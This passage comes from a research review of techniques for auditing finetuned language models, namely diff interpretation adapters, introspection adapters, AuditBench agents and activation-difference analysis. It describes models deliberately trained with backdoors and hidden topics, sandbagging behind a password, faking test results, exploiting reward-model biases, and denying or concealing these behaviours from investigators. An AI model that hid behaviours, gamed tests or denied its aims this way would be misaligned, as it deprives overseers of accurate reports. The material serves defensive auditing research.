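| Gemma3-4B | 4.82 | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.71 | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.72 |

DIT's lead is far larger here than in the news experiment. On the three larger models, the adapter did about as well as o4-mini did when the code had revealed the topic. An investigator would not normally have the code, so the last column is best read as showing how easy the topic is to name once it is visible. On the two smallest models, DIT did somewhat worse, and many of its errors were complete misses. For Gemma3-1B, 72 of 100 answers earned five points and 16 earned one.

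The task was easier than naming an arbitrary topic, because the test topics came from the same list as the training topics. The 100 test topics alone include "Quantum Mechanics", "Quantum Simulation" and "Quantum Theory in Philosophy", so the 4,660 topics that the adapter trained on may well have included some very similar to a test topic. The model still had to pick the right topic from thousands, and asking it directly rarely produced the right answer.

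### An agent that chooses its own questions

A determined investigator can learn more than one limited to twenty fixed questions, so Goel and colleagues also gave the job to an agent built on GPT-5.1. The agent could send up to twenty messages it chose itself to both the finetuned model and the base model, compare the replies, and revise its guess after each one. In principle, this combines the flexibility of an interview with Kempf and colleagues' method of comparing answers.

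The agent did worse than the twenty fixed questions, which went only to the finetuned model. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because of how they planted the behaviour. They had trained the models to stay close to the base model's predictions, which may have hidden the topic better on unfamiliar messages. The fixed questions were not used in training, but they came from the same pool of 450 as the training questions, and on such questions the models sometimes revealed the topic even without the code. The agent's messages were less like the training questions. If this explanation is right, the scores for twenty questions somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, since few investigators would happen to ask questions so similar to the training data.

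Even with a budget of 100 messages on Qwen3-4B, the agent did badly, and its score was rising so slowly that hundreds more would probably not have been enough. When Goel and colleagues told the agent the code, it found most topics within a few messages. It still missed some, perhaps because they gave it only one version of the code, with the last three digits already filled in, and that version failed to trigger the behaviour in some of the models.

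GPT-5.1 ran on a low reasoning setting, and a more capable agent might choose better messages. But any method that relies on conversation works only if the model reveals the topic at some point, and these models were trained specifically not to. The adapter avoids this problem, at least for the kind of hidden behaviour it was trained on.

### How many diffs the training needs

Goel and colleagues trained adapters for the hidden-topic task on Qwen3-4B, using different numbers of diffs. With four diffs, the average score was 1.19, about the same as asking the question directly without an adapter. It rose to 2.32 with 36 diffs, 3.78 with 145, 4.49 with 582 and 4.73 with 1,165.

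After that, a collection four times as large raised the score only to 4.78. With 2,330 diffs the score was lower, at 4.55, which suggests that differences of a tenth or two mean little. About a thousand labelled diffs therefore seem to be enough for one narrow kind of change. We cannot infer from this how many an adapter would need to describe many kinds of change, because every additional diff in this experiment was another topic hidden behind another three-digit code.

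### Diffs of higher rank and full finetunes

The hidden-topic adapter was trained only on rank-1 diffs, the smallest kind that LoRA can produce. Developers usually use a higher rank or finetune every weight, so Goel and colleagues planted the same 100 test topics at ranks from 2 to 64 and tested the original adapter on them. It did just as well, with average scores of 4.54 to 4.79 for Qwen3-4B and 4.80 to 4.88 for Gemma3-4B, and showed no sign of a decline at the higher ranks.

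This is encouraging, but the higher-rank diffs had more capacity but no more content to describe. Each still came from the same 270 questions and contained one topic behind one code. A rank-64 adapter from a real project might contain a writing style, new facts and several side effects, and the experiment does not test whether DIT could distinguish these.

With full finetuning, the average score fell only slightly on Gemma3-4B, to 4.58, but on Qwen3-4B it fell to 2.75. Most of the Qwen answers were either right or useless, with 31 of the 100 earning five points and 43 earning one. Asking the Qwen models twenty questions with the code still led to a score of 4.53, so they had learned their topics. But a single direct question with the code scored only 1.88, compared with 3.28 for the rank-1 diffs. The behaviour may therefore have been weaker after full finetuning, which used a much lower learning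 rate (a setting for how far each training step moves the weights).

A larger DIT adapter did not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 128. On full finetunes, scores improved slightly up to rank 16 and then levelled off, while on rank-1 diffs the adapter's rank made no significant difference. So the adapter's capacity probably does not limit DIT. Including full finetunes in the adapter's training, which they did not do, might help.

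### Adapters that work on only one kind of change

One might expect a topic adapter to produce a useful answer about the dragon boat model, such as that it had learned about boat races. To test this, Goel and colleagues applied each adapter to the other experiment's models. They prompted each adapter with the question it was trained with and had o4-mini convert the answer into the required form, from topic to headline or headline to topic.

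| Method | Hidden topics, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics, Gemma3-4B | News, Qwen3-4B | News, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic adapter | 4.76 | 4.82 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| News adapter | 1.22 | 1.16 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Direct question without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the adapter and the model came from different experiments, between 84% and 94% of the answers received the lowest score. The judge gives two points for a slight similarity, so most answers did not identify even the general subject. On hidden topics, the news adapter was barely better than no adapter.

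The most serious limitation of DIT is that a user has to know what kind of change a finetune contains before choosing an adapter, and someone with an unfamiliar model often does not know this. The adapter also wasn't trained to recognise when its question doesn't apply. Every diff used to train the topic adapter had a hidden topic, so "no hidden topic" was never the correct answer. Any topic it produces for an unfamiliar finetune is therefore a guess to check, even if the wording is confident.

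Goel and colleagues blame the small size and narrow range of their training data, and expect more varied diffs and questions to help. The best support for this is *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used larger models and many more kinds of planted behaviour and got much broader results. Goel and colleagues also suggest giving the adapter access to the model both with and without the diff, and letting the model reason at length before it answers, which would probably require reinforcement learning.

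*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wider range of planted behaviours still leaves a gap. In DIT, the answer is always something that researchers deliberately trained into the model, never an unintended side effect such as a customer-support model becoming worse at refusing harmful requests. Researchers have to measure such side effects before they can train an adapter to report them, because nobody chose them in advance.

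### What the training costs

The thousands of finetuned models were cheap to make. The table gives the average time to train one diff on a single Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, and the cost at a rental price of two dollars an hour.

| Task | Base model | Seconds per diff | Cost per diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic | Gemma3-1B | 10.7 | 0.59 cents |
| Hidden topic | Qwen3-1.7B | 14.7 | 0.82 cents |
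| Hidden topic | Gemma3-4B | 28.2 | 1.57 cents |
| Hidden topic | Qwen3-4B | 29.1 | 1.62 cents |
| Hidden topic | Qwen3-8B | 42.3 | 2.35 cents |
| News | Gemma3-4B | 3.3 | 0.18 cents |
| News | Qwen3-4B | 3.7 | 0.21 cents |

At these prices, training all 4,760 hidden-topic diffs for Qwen3-4B costs about $77, and training all 8,860 news diffs for the same model costs about $19. The hidden-topic diffs take longer to train because they use more examples and because training has to hide the behaviour as well as teach it. Generating the news stories with GPT-4o mini cost more than training on them, at about $120 for around 200 million tokens, but the same stories can be reused for any number of base models.

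Goel and colleagues kept the costs this low by training 8 or 16 diffs at the same time. All of them use the same frozen base model, so the chip has to hold only one copy of it. Each example in a batch then passes through its own pair of LoRA matrices:

outputₜ = XₜW + XₜBₜAₜ

Here Xₜ is the input for diff t, W is the shared weight matrix, and Bₜ and Aₜ are that diff's own matrices. The project trained more than 40,000 diffs this way. The diffs and the DIT adapters are public in an online collection, *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, with a notebook for trying them out.

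Sharing a base model saves this much only when the diffs are small. Full finetuning would need a separate copy of all the weights for each model, and a real project may train on far more than a few hundred short examples. But once an adapter is trained, using it on another finetune takes a single question.

### What is unknown about how the adapter works

Goel and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of how the adapter makes a model describe its own diff, though explaining this was not their main aim. They measured how much the test diffs and the adapter changed each layer, and found that both made larger changes in the second half of the network. The pattern varied between diffs, which suggests that the adapter does not rely on finding the answer in one fixed place in the model. They leave open whether DIT interprets the weights themselves or the activations that the changed weights produce.

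The arithmetic of a single layer favours activations. If x is the input to the layer, its output with both changes applied is

output = W₀x + δx + BAx

where the terms come from the base model, the diff and the DIT adapter. The adapter's term depends only on x. As Yoshida and colleagues note, the adapter therefore cannot process the diff's contribution to the layer separately. In the first layer, x is the same for every finetuned model that gets the same question, because the diffs and the adapter leave alone the step that turns tokens into numbers. Information about the diff can reach the adapter only in later parts of the network, once the diff has altered the activations there.

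Yoshida and colleagues compared an adapter that receives W₀x and δx separately with one of the standard design. The task was to determine whether finetuning had made a model safer or riskier in a certain respect, such as its responses to requests for malware. For finetuned models and types of risk that were new to the adapters, the average score (out of 100, combining several measures of accuracy) was 41.3 with separate inputs and 35.3 with the standard design. For new models and familiar types of risk, the scores were almost the same, at 52.1 and 51.9. So lacking direct access to the diff seems to handicap the standard design in some cases, but not by much.

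The researchers also looked for where in the model the judgement forms. They took pairs of finetuned models, one safer and one riskier than the base model, and began each model's answer with "I became slightly". They then copied activations from one model into the other, one component at a time, to see which copies shifted the next word between "safer" and "riskier". The largest effects came from the term W₀x in the late layers. W₀ is the base model's weights, which both finetuned models share, so the difference must come from the inputs x. This is consistent with the base model's weights doing much of the processing that turns altered activations into words. However, the evidence comes from a safety question with very few possible answers, and naming one of thousands of topics may work differently.

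Other evidence also suggests that the adapter needs to add little to the model. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved more than two-thirds of the performance of Shenoy and colleagues' full introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that such adapters draw out an ability the model already has, which is consistent with the steering vectors that Wang and colleagues found in the risk experiment.

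Goel and colleagues suggest that, to report a hidden topic, a model may only need to activate some version of the behaviour. On this account, the adapter takes the place of the missing code by activating the topic, and the model then names the topic instead of working it into an answer about something else. This would explain why an adapter can produce the topic without being able to produce the code. The adapter cannot simply be imitating the codes from its training, because it did nearly as well on models with an entirely different type of trigger.

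It might also explain the failure to transfer between the two tasks. Something that brings out a topic the model favours may not bring out a story it produces when asked for news. One could test this idea by comparing, in a single finetuned model, the activations that the adapter produces with those that the correct code produces.

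## Introspection adapters: one reporter for many kinds of behaviour

Shenoy and colleagues built the introspection adapter (IA) to overcome DIT's main weakness, that each adapter works on only one kind of change. They kept the basic design, a single LoRA adapter trained across many finetuned models with known descriptions. But they planted eight kinds of behaviour and worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, while Goel and colleagues' largest model had eight billion parameters. They also added a second stage of training that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They think the size of the model mattered most.

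With this adapter, models can often describe behaviours unlike any the adapter was trained on, including some that other researchers planted by different methods and trained the models to deny. They also often describe behaviours they do not have.

### The planted behaviours

Shenoy and colleagues made 682 finetuned models for training and testing the adapter.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
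| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a medical expert who puts safety first |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, and also has harmless quirks that distract from it |
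| Hidden abilities | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

For most categories, they instructed a language model to show a chosen behaviour, collected its answers, and had an LLM judge discard those that did not show it. They then finetuned a copy of the base model on the remaining answers. The correct description is a first-person sentence, such as one saying that the model introduces errors when asked to fix spelling. Goel and colleagues' adapters learned to answer one fixed question, but an introspection adapter learns from about a hundred, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics or which harmful tendency is most typical of it.

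An adapter could learn to rely on accidental clues in such data. For example, if a model's training answers state the rule of thumb they follow, the adapter only has to make the model repeat it. Shenoy and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite these answers to remove any mention of the rule. They also gave each backdoor model 1,000 examples in which the wrong trigger gets an ordinary answer. In the datasets for rare quirks, only 6% to 15% of the 10,000 examples show the quirk.

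Some of the rare-quirk models never showed their quirk when tested, so the adapter was learning to report behaviour they did not show. On Qwen3-14B, leaving these models out of training made no clear difference.

### Training on pairs of better and worse reports

The first stage trains the adapter on questions and correct descriptions, as in DIT, with no examples of plausible but wrong reports. The second stage adds such examples through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other.

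Shenoy and colleagues keep 10% of the planted behaviours out of the first stage. They then apply the adapter to the models with those behaviours, collect its reports, and have an LLM judge score each one from 1 to 10 against the true description. A report that identifies the exact behaviour gets 10, and one that gets the general behaviour right but misses an important detail gets 7. A statement that could be true of any assistant gets 3 or 4, and a description of some other behaviour gets 1 or 2. They add the true description to the collection with a score of 10, along with several descriptions of unrelated behaviours with a score of 1.

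Two reports can form a pair if the better one scores at least 7 and the other scores at least two points lower. Suppose a model deliberately does badly on number theory. A report that the model does badly on maths scores 7, so it can be the better report in a pair with "I try to be helpful and accurate". It can also be the worse report in a pair with the true description, which trains the adapter to be more specific.

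For each pair, DPO adjusts the adapter to increase

[log P(y⁺) − log P₀(y⁺)] − [log P(y⁻) − log P₀(y⁻)]

where y⁺ is the better report and y⁻ the worse one, P is the probability of a report with the adapter in its current state, and P₀ is its probability with the adapter as the first stage left it. The quantity grows when training makes the better report more likely, or the worse one less likely, than at the start.

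Shenoy and colleagues trained two adapters on the same seven categories, one with DPO and one without. The DPO adapter reported correctly more often overall, and the gains were largest on the obscured harmful behaviours and on AuditBench, the set of models that deny what they learned. The researchers suspect that DPO suppresses invented behaviours, but they compared only how often the reports were correct and did not count false reports on models with nothing to report.

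DPO may also help because more of the first kind of training would have been useless. In another experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, dropping 60% of the behaviours from each category did not worsen the results on AuditBench. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that an adapter trained only on correct descriptions soon memorises its training models. Its training loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, while its results on AuditBench peaked early and then declined slightly.

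### Larger models and more varied training

Shenoy and colleagues mostly report a verbalization rate, the share of a model's answers that correctly state its planted behaviour. The judge is lenient about detail. If a model gives very long answers, for example, a report that it has "issues with response length" counts as correct.

They trained adapters on the same five categories for three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on behaviours held out of training. The verbalization rate rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so model size alone does not explain the increase.

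Training on more categories also helped, but mainly with new behaviours from familiar categories. On Qwen3-14B, the rate for these behaviours rose from 20.5% with one training category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, and did not rise further with seven.

Part of this difference may come from the questions, which Shenoy and colleagues adapted to each category. One question for the rule-of-thumb models even describes the task. The small AuditBench models are also imperfect test cases, since almost half of those in the check described earlier did not reliably show their behaviour. But this probably does not explain the whole gap. A developer can expect good results for a particular kind of behaviour by including it in the training, but should expect much worse results when they do not know what to look for.

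Adding a category can even make the results worse. With Llama 3.3 70B and no DPO, including the benign roles lowered the average verbalization rate on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that seeing so many examples of helpful behaviour made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful. If so, its reports depend partly on which behaviours were common in its training, as well as on the model it is applied to. An adapter that tends to report harmful behaviour has an advantage on AuditBench, where the behaviours are meant to be concerning, but might do worse on ordinary finetunes.

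Boëlle and colleagues found a cheap way to get more varied training without finetuning more models. They mix the weights of two finetuned models from the same collection:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The mixed model tends to behave somewhat like both, so its correct description combines theirs. With mixed models making up 75% of the training examples, the verbalization rate on AuditBench was 4.7 percentage points higher than without them, averaged over six training runs.

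Mixing also made the adapter less sensitive to how the model was finetuned. Boëlle and colleagues trained adapters for Gemma 3 1B on rank-1 finetunes for ordinary language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi, and tested them on rank-64 finetunes. The average score rose from 3.89 to 4.19 out of five. However, the training data included other models finetuned for the same tasks, so the adapters only had to identify a familiar task in a new finetune.

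### Whether the models already had the answer

Very small adapters can be partly effective. On Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues trained a single vector to add to the activations at one layer, the same for every text and model. This raised the verbalization rate to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. The rank-1 adapter mentioned earlier, also on a single layer, did much better. The small adapters worked best around the middle of the network and worse in later layers, perhaps because too little computation remained for them to influence the answer.

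Shenoy and colleagues conclude from these results that the adapter draws out an ability the models already have. The same adapter is applied to every model, so it cannot itself contain the right answer for each. This is equally true of large adapters, but the results with small ones are also evidence that putting the information into words takes little extra processing.

The single list of numbers is the strongest test of this idea, and it had a modest effect. If the rate without an adapter was below 10% here too, the list raised it to less than 24%, so a fixed push was probably not enough for most behaviours.

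Shenoy and colleagues also looked at the activations of one model that had learned to add a caution label to every sentence, listing possible hazards and protective gear. They used the logit lens, which converts activations from intermediate layers into vocabulary tokens as if they came from the last layer. When the model answered a question about itself without an adapter, words related to the quirk appeared in the middle layers but faded before the end. With a rank-1 adapter, they lasted to the final layer and appeared in the answer. This is consistent with the model already having the information before the adapter was added, but the result covers only one quirk. A model that is about to write a caution label would also have words for hazards in its activations, so their presence does not show that the model knows it has the habit.

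*AuditBench* provides some independent evidence. Before its models were trained to deny their behaviours, those that had learned from example conversations admitted to them on about 9% of test prompts. Models that had learned from documents admitted to them on about 51%, but those documents described the behaviour in words, so the 9% is more relevant here. It suggests that some models could state what they had learned from examples, though not reliably.

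None of this settles whether the models introspect. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Shenoy and colleagues call the result "faithful introspection". In the full paper, however, they leave the question to future work, noting that strict introspection would require a model to have access to facts about itself that the training data alone does not reveal.

### AuditBench and the investigating agent

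AuditBench tests whether an investigator can find a behaviour that a model denies having. Its main models all play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. One praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third makes up citations about AI safety.

The makers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate it, or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to teach the models not to confess. In the milder one, a language model tried to get confessions out of a version of Claude told to play PRISM-4 and show the behaviour. Another language model removed the revealing parts of any confession, and the makers trained the finetuned model on the edited conversations. The stricter method also used the original confessions as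 examples of what not to write. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them give 56 models in total.

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model, give it instructions, and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if an LLM judge finds any of them right. It investigates each model 16 times with each tool.

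| Extra tool | Average success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | *AuditBench* |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% | *AuditBench* |
| Many prefilled answers | 51.6% | *AuditBench* |
| Many generated user messages | 53.2% | *AuditBench* |
| Many text completions | 58.0% | *AuditBench* |
| Activation oracle | 44% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Introspection adapter | 59% | Shenoy and colleagues |

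An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, was the best of the tools that read a model's internals. In Shenoy and colleagues' own comparison, the next-best tool scored 53%, well behind the adapter. But a later version of the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for text completions, which would reduce the adapter's lead to about one point. The results may not be strictly comparable, since the rate without an extra tool also changed slightly, from about 37% to 35.5%.

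The text-completion tool needs no trained adapter. A second language model writes up to 100 text openings, the finetuned model continues them without chat formatting, and the agent reads the results. This works very well for models that learned from documents, with success rates of 86.6% after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stricter one. Similarly, in the news experiment, letting the model write one story revealed almost as much as the DIT adapter did. On models that learned from conversations and had the stricter concealment training, none of the extra tools in the AuditBench paper beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

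An agent can also have good evidence and fail to use it. Some agents read summaries describing a model's planted behaviour, which was to become more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but mistook it for sycophancy. This may help explain why the introspection adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models (89%), while the agent using it succeeded only 59% of the time. The 89% figure is also a lenient measure, because it requires only one correct description among many, and the agent still has to recognise which one is correct.

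### A model with 52 habits and one aim

Each AuditBench model has a single planted behaviour, while the reward-model sycophant has dozens, all serving one purpose. Marks and others built the original sycophant for an exercise in which teams of researchers had to discover its hidden aim. Shenoy and colleagues tested a public version based on Llama 3.3 70B. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes that version.

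A reward model scores a chat assistant's answers during training, usually in place of human ratings. If the reward model has a bias, such as preferring answers that recommend a film, the assistant can score higher by exploiting it. Sheshadri and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents about 52 such biases. They then used DPO to train it to exploit all but five, which they held out as a test, and finally trained it to hide its aim. The finished model adds chocolate to recipes, writes numbers with unnecessary decimal places and encourages users to vote.

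Shenoy and colleagues asked this model 100 general questions. Its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the introspection adapter and only two without it. One of the 16 was among the five left out of the DPO stage, although the model had been trained on documents describing it. Sixteen is a good result for a single model, because every model used to train the adapter had just one behaviour to report, or one main behaviour among distractions.

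But the model's answers never mentioned that it was trying to please reward models. A developer who saw only the 16 habits might correct them one by one without realising that they had a common cause.

This failure also limits the claim that adapters draw out whatever a model already knows. Before the concealment training, the model could explain its aim. When a user asked about its odd use of probabilities, it answered that the habit came from biases in reward models. Afterwards, it gave harmless explanations instead. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a single pattern in the final model's activations both when it exploited several different biases and when it read the documents about them. So the final model probably still contained something that connected the habits. The adapter may have missed it because the concealment training specifically targeted this explanation, or because the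 adapter had learned to report behaviours and not the reasons behind them.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on two other kinds of model. On models that hide abilities, 33.0% of its reports described deliberate underperformance, compared with a false-alarm rate of 15.8% on AuditBench models. On nine covertly finetuned models, a list of five predictions based on its reports included the true behaviour 57.8% of the time.

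### Reports of behaviours that are not there

The main objection to introspection adapters is that they produce too many false reports, a limitation Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to make the model report one anyway, especially if it is the base model.

Such claims can be persistent. Shenoy and colleagues print one list of five predictions that a language model compiled by looking for claims that recurred across many answers. The first prediction is that the finetuned model plays down medical emergencies, which is a common false report with this adapter, and the correct description comes second. Getting the same report repeatedly is therefore not enough to show that it is true.

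The training does little to discourage this. As with DIT's topic adapter, every model used in training has a behaviour to report. In DPO, the better report in a pair must come close to describing that behaviour, so an answer such as "I have no unusual behaviour" can never be the better one. DPO can therefore teach the adapter to report the right behaviour more often, but not when to report none.

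*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) independently tested an introspection adapter on eight finetunes of Qwen3-14B. Seven had a hidden behaviour, such as switching to French after a certain token or slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes, and the eighth was a control. The share of correct reports ranged from 0.00 to 1.00, depending on the behaviour and on how the model was finetuned. Where the adapter failed, more than 95% of its answers described behaviours that the model did not have, rather than being vague or empty. A developer who sees only the answers would find it hard to tell such a failure from a success.

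Shenoy and colleagues suggest better DPO training, better calibration, or training the adapter to abstain. They also say that the verbalization rate measures only how often the adapter finds a real behaviour, and they recommend the adapter for exploring what might be wrong with a model. On this view, a report is a lead to follow up, and false reports mainly waste time.

The AuditBench results partly support this, because the agent did better with the adapter's reports than without them, even though many were probably false. But steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agents that followed up these admissions did worse than agents with no extra tool. An agent also has to know how to test a report, which is difficult if the behaviour needs a trigger that is missing from the report.

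Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on additional questions, including whether the model has a particular behaviour. With the adapter, the model answered more than 90% of these correctly, which suggests that developers could check each report more easily by asking such questions. A harder test would be to ask about behaviours that were falsely reported, because the adapter already makes the model claim to have them.

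Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model. They take the model's average activations on up to 500 prompts from its finetuning data and subtract its average activations on the same number of ordinary prompts. The difference is a direction that should represent the learned behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep the activations close to this direction while the model answers general questions about itself. Another loss term keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English, so that a model finetuned to switch to French, for example, says that it does this instead of answering in French.

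This training uses no written description of the behaviour, yet the adapter detected all seven behaviours and produced roughly half as many false reports as the introspection adapter. When Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced the direction with a random one, the model did not report its behaviour. But their method needs the finetuning data, which an outside investigator often does not have. Their training prompts also include the start of the model's answer, sometimes with "Yes" and the beginning of a sentence about something unusual. This may encourage false reports when a model has nothing unusual to describe.

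### Behaviours that were there before the finetuning

An adapter may also report a behaviour that the base model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by using an AuditBench model as the base model. They planted other behaviours in copies of it and trained an adapter to report only those. All the copies had the original AuditBench behaviour, so the adapter could have learned to treat it as normal.

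They did this with two behaviours: praising only Anthropic researchers, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. When they applied each adapter to its own base model, 8% and 10% of the answers correctly described these behaviours, compared with 0% without an adapter. When they instead added the same behaviours after training an adapter on the ordinary base model, the rates were 22% and 26%. Both adapters had only the first stage of training, on two categories.

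The lower rates are still notable because the adapters never learned to report these behaviours. They also mean that a report can be true of the finetuned model without describing anything that finetuning changed. As with direct questions, a developer can ask the base model the same question, this time with the adapter applied, and discount any report that both models give. This should also remove some of the adapter's most common false reports, since many of them already appear with the base model. It would not remove false reports that appear only after finetuning.

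## Comparing the models before and after finetuning

An introspection adapter relies on the finetuned model to describe how it changed. Another approach is to run the same text through the base and finetuned models and compare what they compute. This doesn't require either model to answer questions about itself, and it avoids having to train hundreds of labelled finetunes first. However, the comparison produces lists of numbers or isolated words, which a person or another language model has to interpret.

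### The average change in activations

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) compares the two models on text unrelated to the finetuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that finetuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on such text, and that the shift reveals the subject.

To measure the shift, they ran 10,000 samples of general text through both models and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample. For the token in position j of sample i, the difference is

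δᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ(finetuned) − hᵢⱼ(base)

where h is the list of numbers that the layer produces. They then averaged over the samples, separately for each position:

δ̄ⱼ = (1/10,000) Σᵢ δᵢⱼ

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each text. For example, if the differences on two texts are (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), which keeps only the part they share. This gives one list of numbers for each of the five positions. Minder and colleagues also tried positions up to 128 and found that later positions generally carried less information.

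They read these averages in three ways. One is the logit lens, which Shenoy and colleagues also used on their caution-label model. Another is Patchscope, which uses a prompt of repeated items, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", that ends in a question mark. A model that continues this pattern repeats whatever the last item is. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ̄ⱼ, so that the model's next token expresses the difference as a word. Words from the prompt can also appear in the results, so they use three different prompts and keep only tokens that appear with all three. Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens.

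The third way is to steer the finetuned model. While it writes an answer, the researchers add the average difference to its activations at every token:

h(steered) = h(finetuned) + αδ̄ⱼ

This method pushes the model further in the direction finetuning already moved it. It searches for the largest strength α at which a language model still judges the text coherent.

One test model, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". The training data never mentioned cats, so the model cannot have been repeating memorised text.

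Another model, a version of Gemma 3 1B, had learned from invented documents that professionals bake cakes at 450°F with butter straight from the freezer. Patchscope returned words for cooking, science and art. When asked for the same joke, the steered model began what looks like the title of a document on the science of cake baking. Across the test models that had learned from ordinary text, the steered answers were very similar in content to the finetuning data, even though nobody had given ADL any of it.

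### An agent with clues about 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms built from seven models with one to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice, six had learned to play a game about a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats.

The researchers gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what each model had learned. For each model, the agent received the top 20 tokens from Patchscope and from the logit lens at each of the five positions, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It could then ask a limited number of questions, each sent to both the finetuned and base models. A second agent received only the unsteered answers but could ask up to 50 questions.

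An LLM judge graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had identified the broad aim, such as the topic of the false facts, and higher grades required details.

| Agent | At least 2 | At least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| With ADL, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL therefore identified the broad aim more than twice as often, and did well on details 30 times as often. The second ratio is very sensitive to small changes because the agent without ADL almost never reached a grade of 4. Each of the 33 models counts for 3%, so one success on details by that agent would have brought the ratio down to about ten. A more informative result is that, even with ADL, the agent missed most of the details for about seven models in ten.

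The advantage also varied with the kind of model. Ordinary questions worked very well on the word-game models, whose replies openly stated that they were playing a game. The agent found the cat-loving model's preference from ADL's clues without asking any questions. For the models with emergent misalignment, the clues alone revealed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of six cases.

The result does not seem to depend on GPT-5. Minder and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with two other models as judges, and neither change clearly affected the grades. With a weaker model as the agent, ADL's clues made a larger difference.

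### Why the change is so easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every document in the finetuning data is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by predicting text about cakes regardless of context. Training doesn't penalise this, because the data contains no text about anything else.

They tested this explanation by removing the shift. Let u be the average difference δ̄ⱼ scaled to length 1. The researchers ran both models on the same text and changed the finetuned model's activations to

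h(ablated) = h(finetuned) − u [u · (h(finetuned) − h(base))]

The expression in square brackets measures how much the two models differ along u. Subtracting that amount returns the finetuned model to the base model's value along u and leaves everything else unchanged.

If the shift is overfitting, removing it should worsen the model's predictions on the finetuning documents and improve them on ordinary text. Removing it did worsen predictions on the finetuning documents for all three small models in the experiment. On ordinary text, predictions improved for the Qwen and Llama models. They became slightly worse for Gemma, but by about as much as when the researchers removed unrelated directions taken from the base model's own activations. The researchers think finetuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that restoring the base model's values in any direction caused some disruption.

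The shift can be strong enough to stand out from a much larger change. In another experiment, Minder and colleagues compared finetuned chat models with the original pretrained models, which had no chat training, so the difference included everything the models had learned about being an assistant as well as one false fact. The agent still did about as well as before.

If uniform data causes the shift, mixing in ordinary text should weaken it. The researchers kept the 40,000 invented documents about each false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text. Even the smallest amount greatly reduced the readable traces. With equal amounts of invented and ordinary text, the agents' average grade never exceeded 2. With twice as much ordinary text as invented text, steering brought out the finetuning data little more than no steering did.

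But the added text sometimes also weakened what the model had learned. Llama 3.2 1B lost its readable traces with just 4,000 added samples, and it became less likely to endorse the false facts. That drop was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, which kept most of the learned belief even though the added text hid most of the traces.

### The objection to testing on narrow finetunes

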